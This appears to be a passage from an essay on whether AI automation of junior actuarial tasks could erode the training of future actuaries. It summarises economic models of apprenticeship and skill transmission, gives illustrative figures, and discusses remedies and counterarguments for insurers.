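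Suppose a trained actuary using AI produces work worth £300,000 a year, and a novice who can just outperform AI produces £100,000. The ratio is 3, which is high enough to guarantee that training is safe. Better AI then raises these figures to £360,000 and £150,000. The trained actuary is more productive, but the ratio has dropped to 2.4 and the guarantee no longer holds.

The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody appears to have measured the ratio for actuaries, so an insurer shouldn't use it as a rule for hiring. Insurers can still learn from the model that high productivity among senior actuaries doesn't guarantee that firms will train their successors.

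The assumption that juniors can't pay for their training later also points to some remedies. Kellogg Insight mentions government grants or loans, and contracts under which trainees work for lower pay for a period after training. Silicon Continent suggests that competitors could share training costs, and cites a Singaporean scheme that refunds up to 90% of wage costs for certified training.

### Ide on who learns from whom

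In Garicano and Rayo's model, the danger is that training stops being profitable. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that skill can decline even if every junior still has a job and a mentor.

In Ide's model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. An expert needs several novices for routine tasks, but machines do some of those tasks better. As in the apprenticeship model, novices can't borrow to pay for training, and wages can't fall below zero.

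When machines take over more routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. The best experts therefore train fewer people, and the novices they no longer take go to weaker experts who previously had none. Output rises immediately because the machines are more productive and more experts are working. But the next generation learns from worse mentors on average, so skill grows more slowly from then on.

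The long-run growth of output from one generation to the next is:

growth factor = (novices per expert)^θ

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. In Ide's illustration, which is not a forecast, θ is 0.5 and automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. The growth factor falls from 1.30 to 1.10. Output is at first 68% higher than it would have been without automation, but this advantage has disappeared three generations later.

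A loss of human skill can leave society as a whole worse off, if we give enough weight to the future. The best experts don't take into account all the benefit their novices would later bring to others, and the novices can't pay the experts for it.

Ide also describes cases where automation does no harm. If AI cuts supervision time enough for experts to take on many more projects, the best experts may train more novices in total. Automating tasks that teach nothing doesn't reduce learning either, and technology that creates new work for novices increases it. The important question for an insurer is therefore whether its best reserving actuaries still work with trainees, and on which tasks.

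The evidence for Ide's mechanism is indirect. Ide cites one study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, and another in which early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms. Other studies found gains for younger workers or, in Denmark, little effect on earnings. None of these studies shows whether juniors moved to weaker mentors. The evidence that mentors matter is stronger, since young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

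Actuaries learn much of their theory from exams and textbooks, so the assumption that novices copy their mentor's skill exactly is too strong for them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) allows for this by treating experience as a stock that people must keep renewing through both theory and practice. Professions that depend more on practice lose more when routine work disappears.

A newer paper, *The Capability Transfer* (2026), models a remedy in which firms have juniors do some of the work that AI can't yet do, without AI help. In the model, this lowers the quality of current work but lets juniors keep building skill. The paper acknowledges that the model may overstate the loss of quality because it doesn't separate practice from work that the firm delivers. For example, a trainee could estimate a reserve without AI as an exercise while the insurer uses a colleague's estimate. The paper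 also notes that nobody has tested whether restricting AI protects learning when feedback is slow and ambiguous, as it is in reserving.

### The case that the loss will not matter

The simplest counterargument is that AI will become reliable enough to work without skilled reviewers. In the break-even example, an assistant with an error rate of 4% or less would at least match the old result on ordinary work without a reviewer. For work under a new regulation, where skilled reviewers left errors in 8% of cases, the assistant's error rate would have to fall from 20% to 8%. Both are possible, but an insurer would need to measure the error rate on unfamiliar work and check that the remaining errors were neither unusually large nor common to the whole industry.

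AI could also teach the skills that junior work used to teach. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that simulated practice could let people build expertise faster than they could on the job, though they might have to pay for it rather than earn while they learn. A trainee could estimate reserves from hundreds of old claims triangles and see at once how each one turned out, without waiting years for the payments. The university trial of lecturers' AI tools gives some support to the idea that well-designed AI can teach, though it measured exam results. A simulator built from past claims also may not prepare trainees for a new kind of problem.

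Like Poon Affat's panel, The Actuary's *Actuarial Judgment Elevated* (2026) treats the profession's move to computers as reassuring. But it also says that knowing when to override a model takes years to learn and can't be delegated to AI. If so, the profession still needs a way for people to spend those years learning.

Anyone who concludes that the loss of skill won't matter must assume either that AI's error rate will fall enough in both routine and unfamiliar work, or that new forms of training will replace the old ones. Those who expect it to make results worse must assume that reviewers will lose skill or fail to gain it, that better AI won't make up for this, and that no one will pay for other training.

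Employers have to decide whether to keep training actuaries before they know which assumptions are right, because a trainee hired in 2027 may not review a reserve alone until the 2030s. An insurer that trains actuaries it turns out not to need wastes the money it spent training them, but if it stops training and turns out to need them, it will have to wait years for new ones or compete for the few that other insurers have trained.
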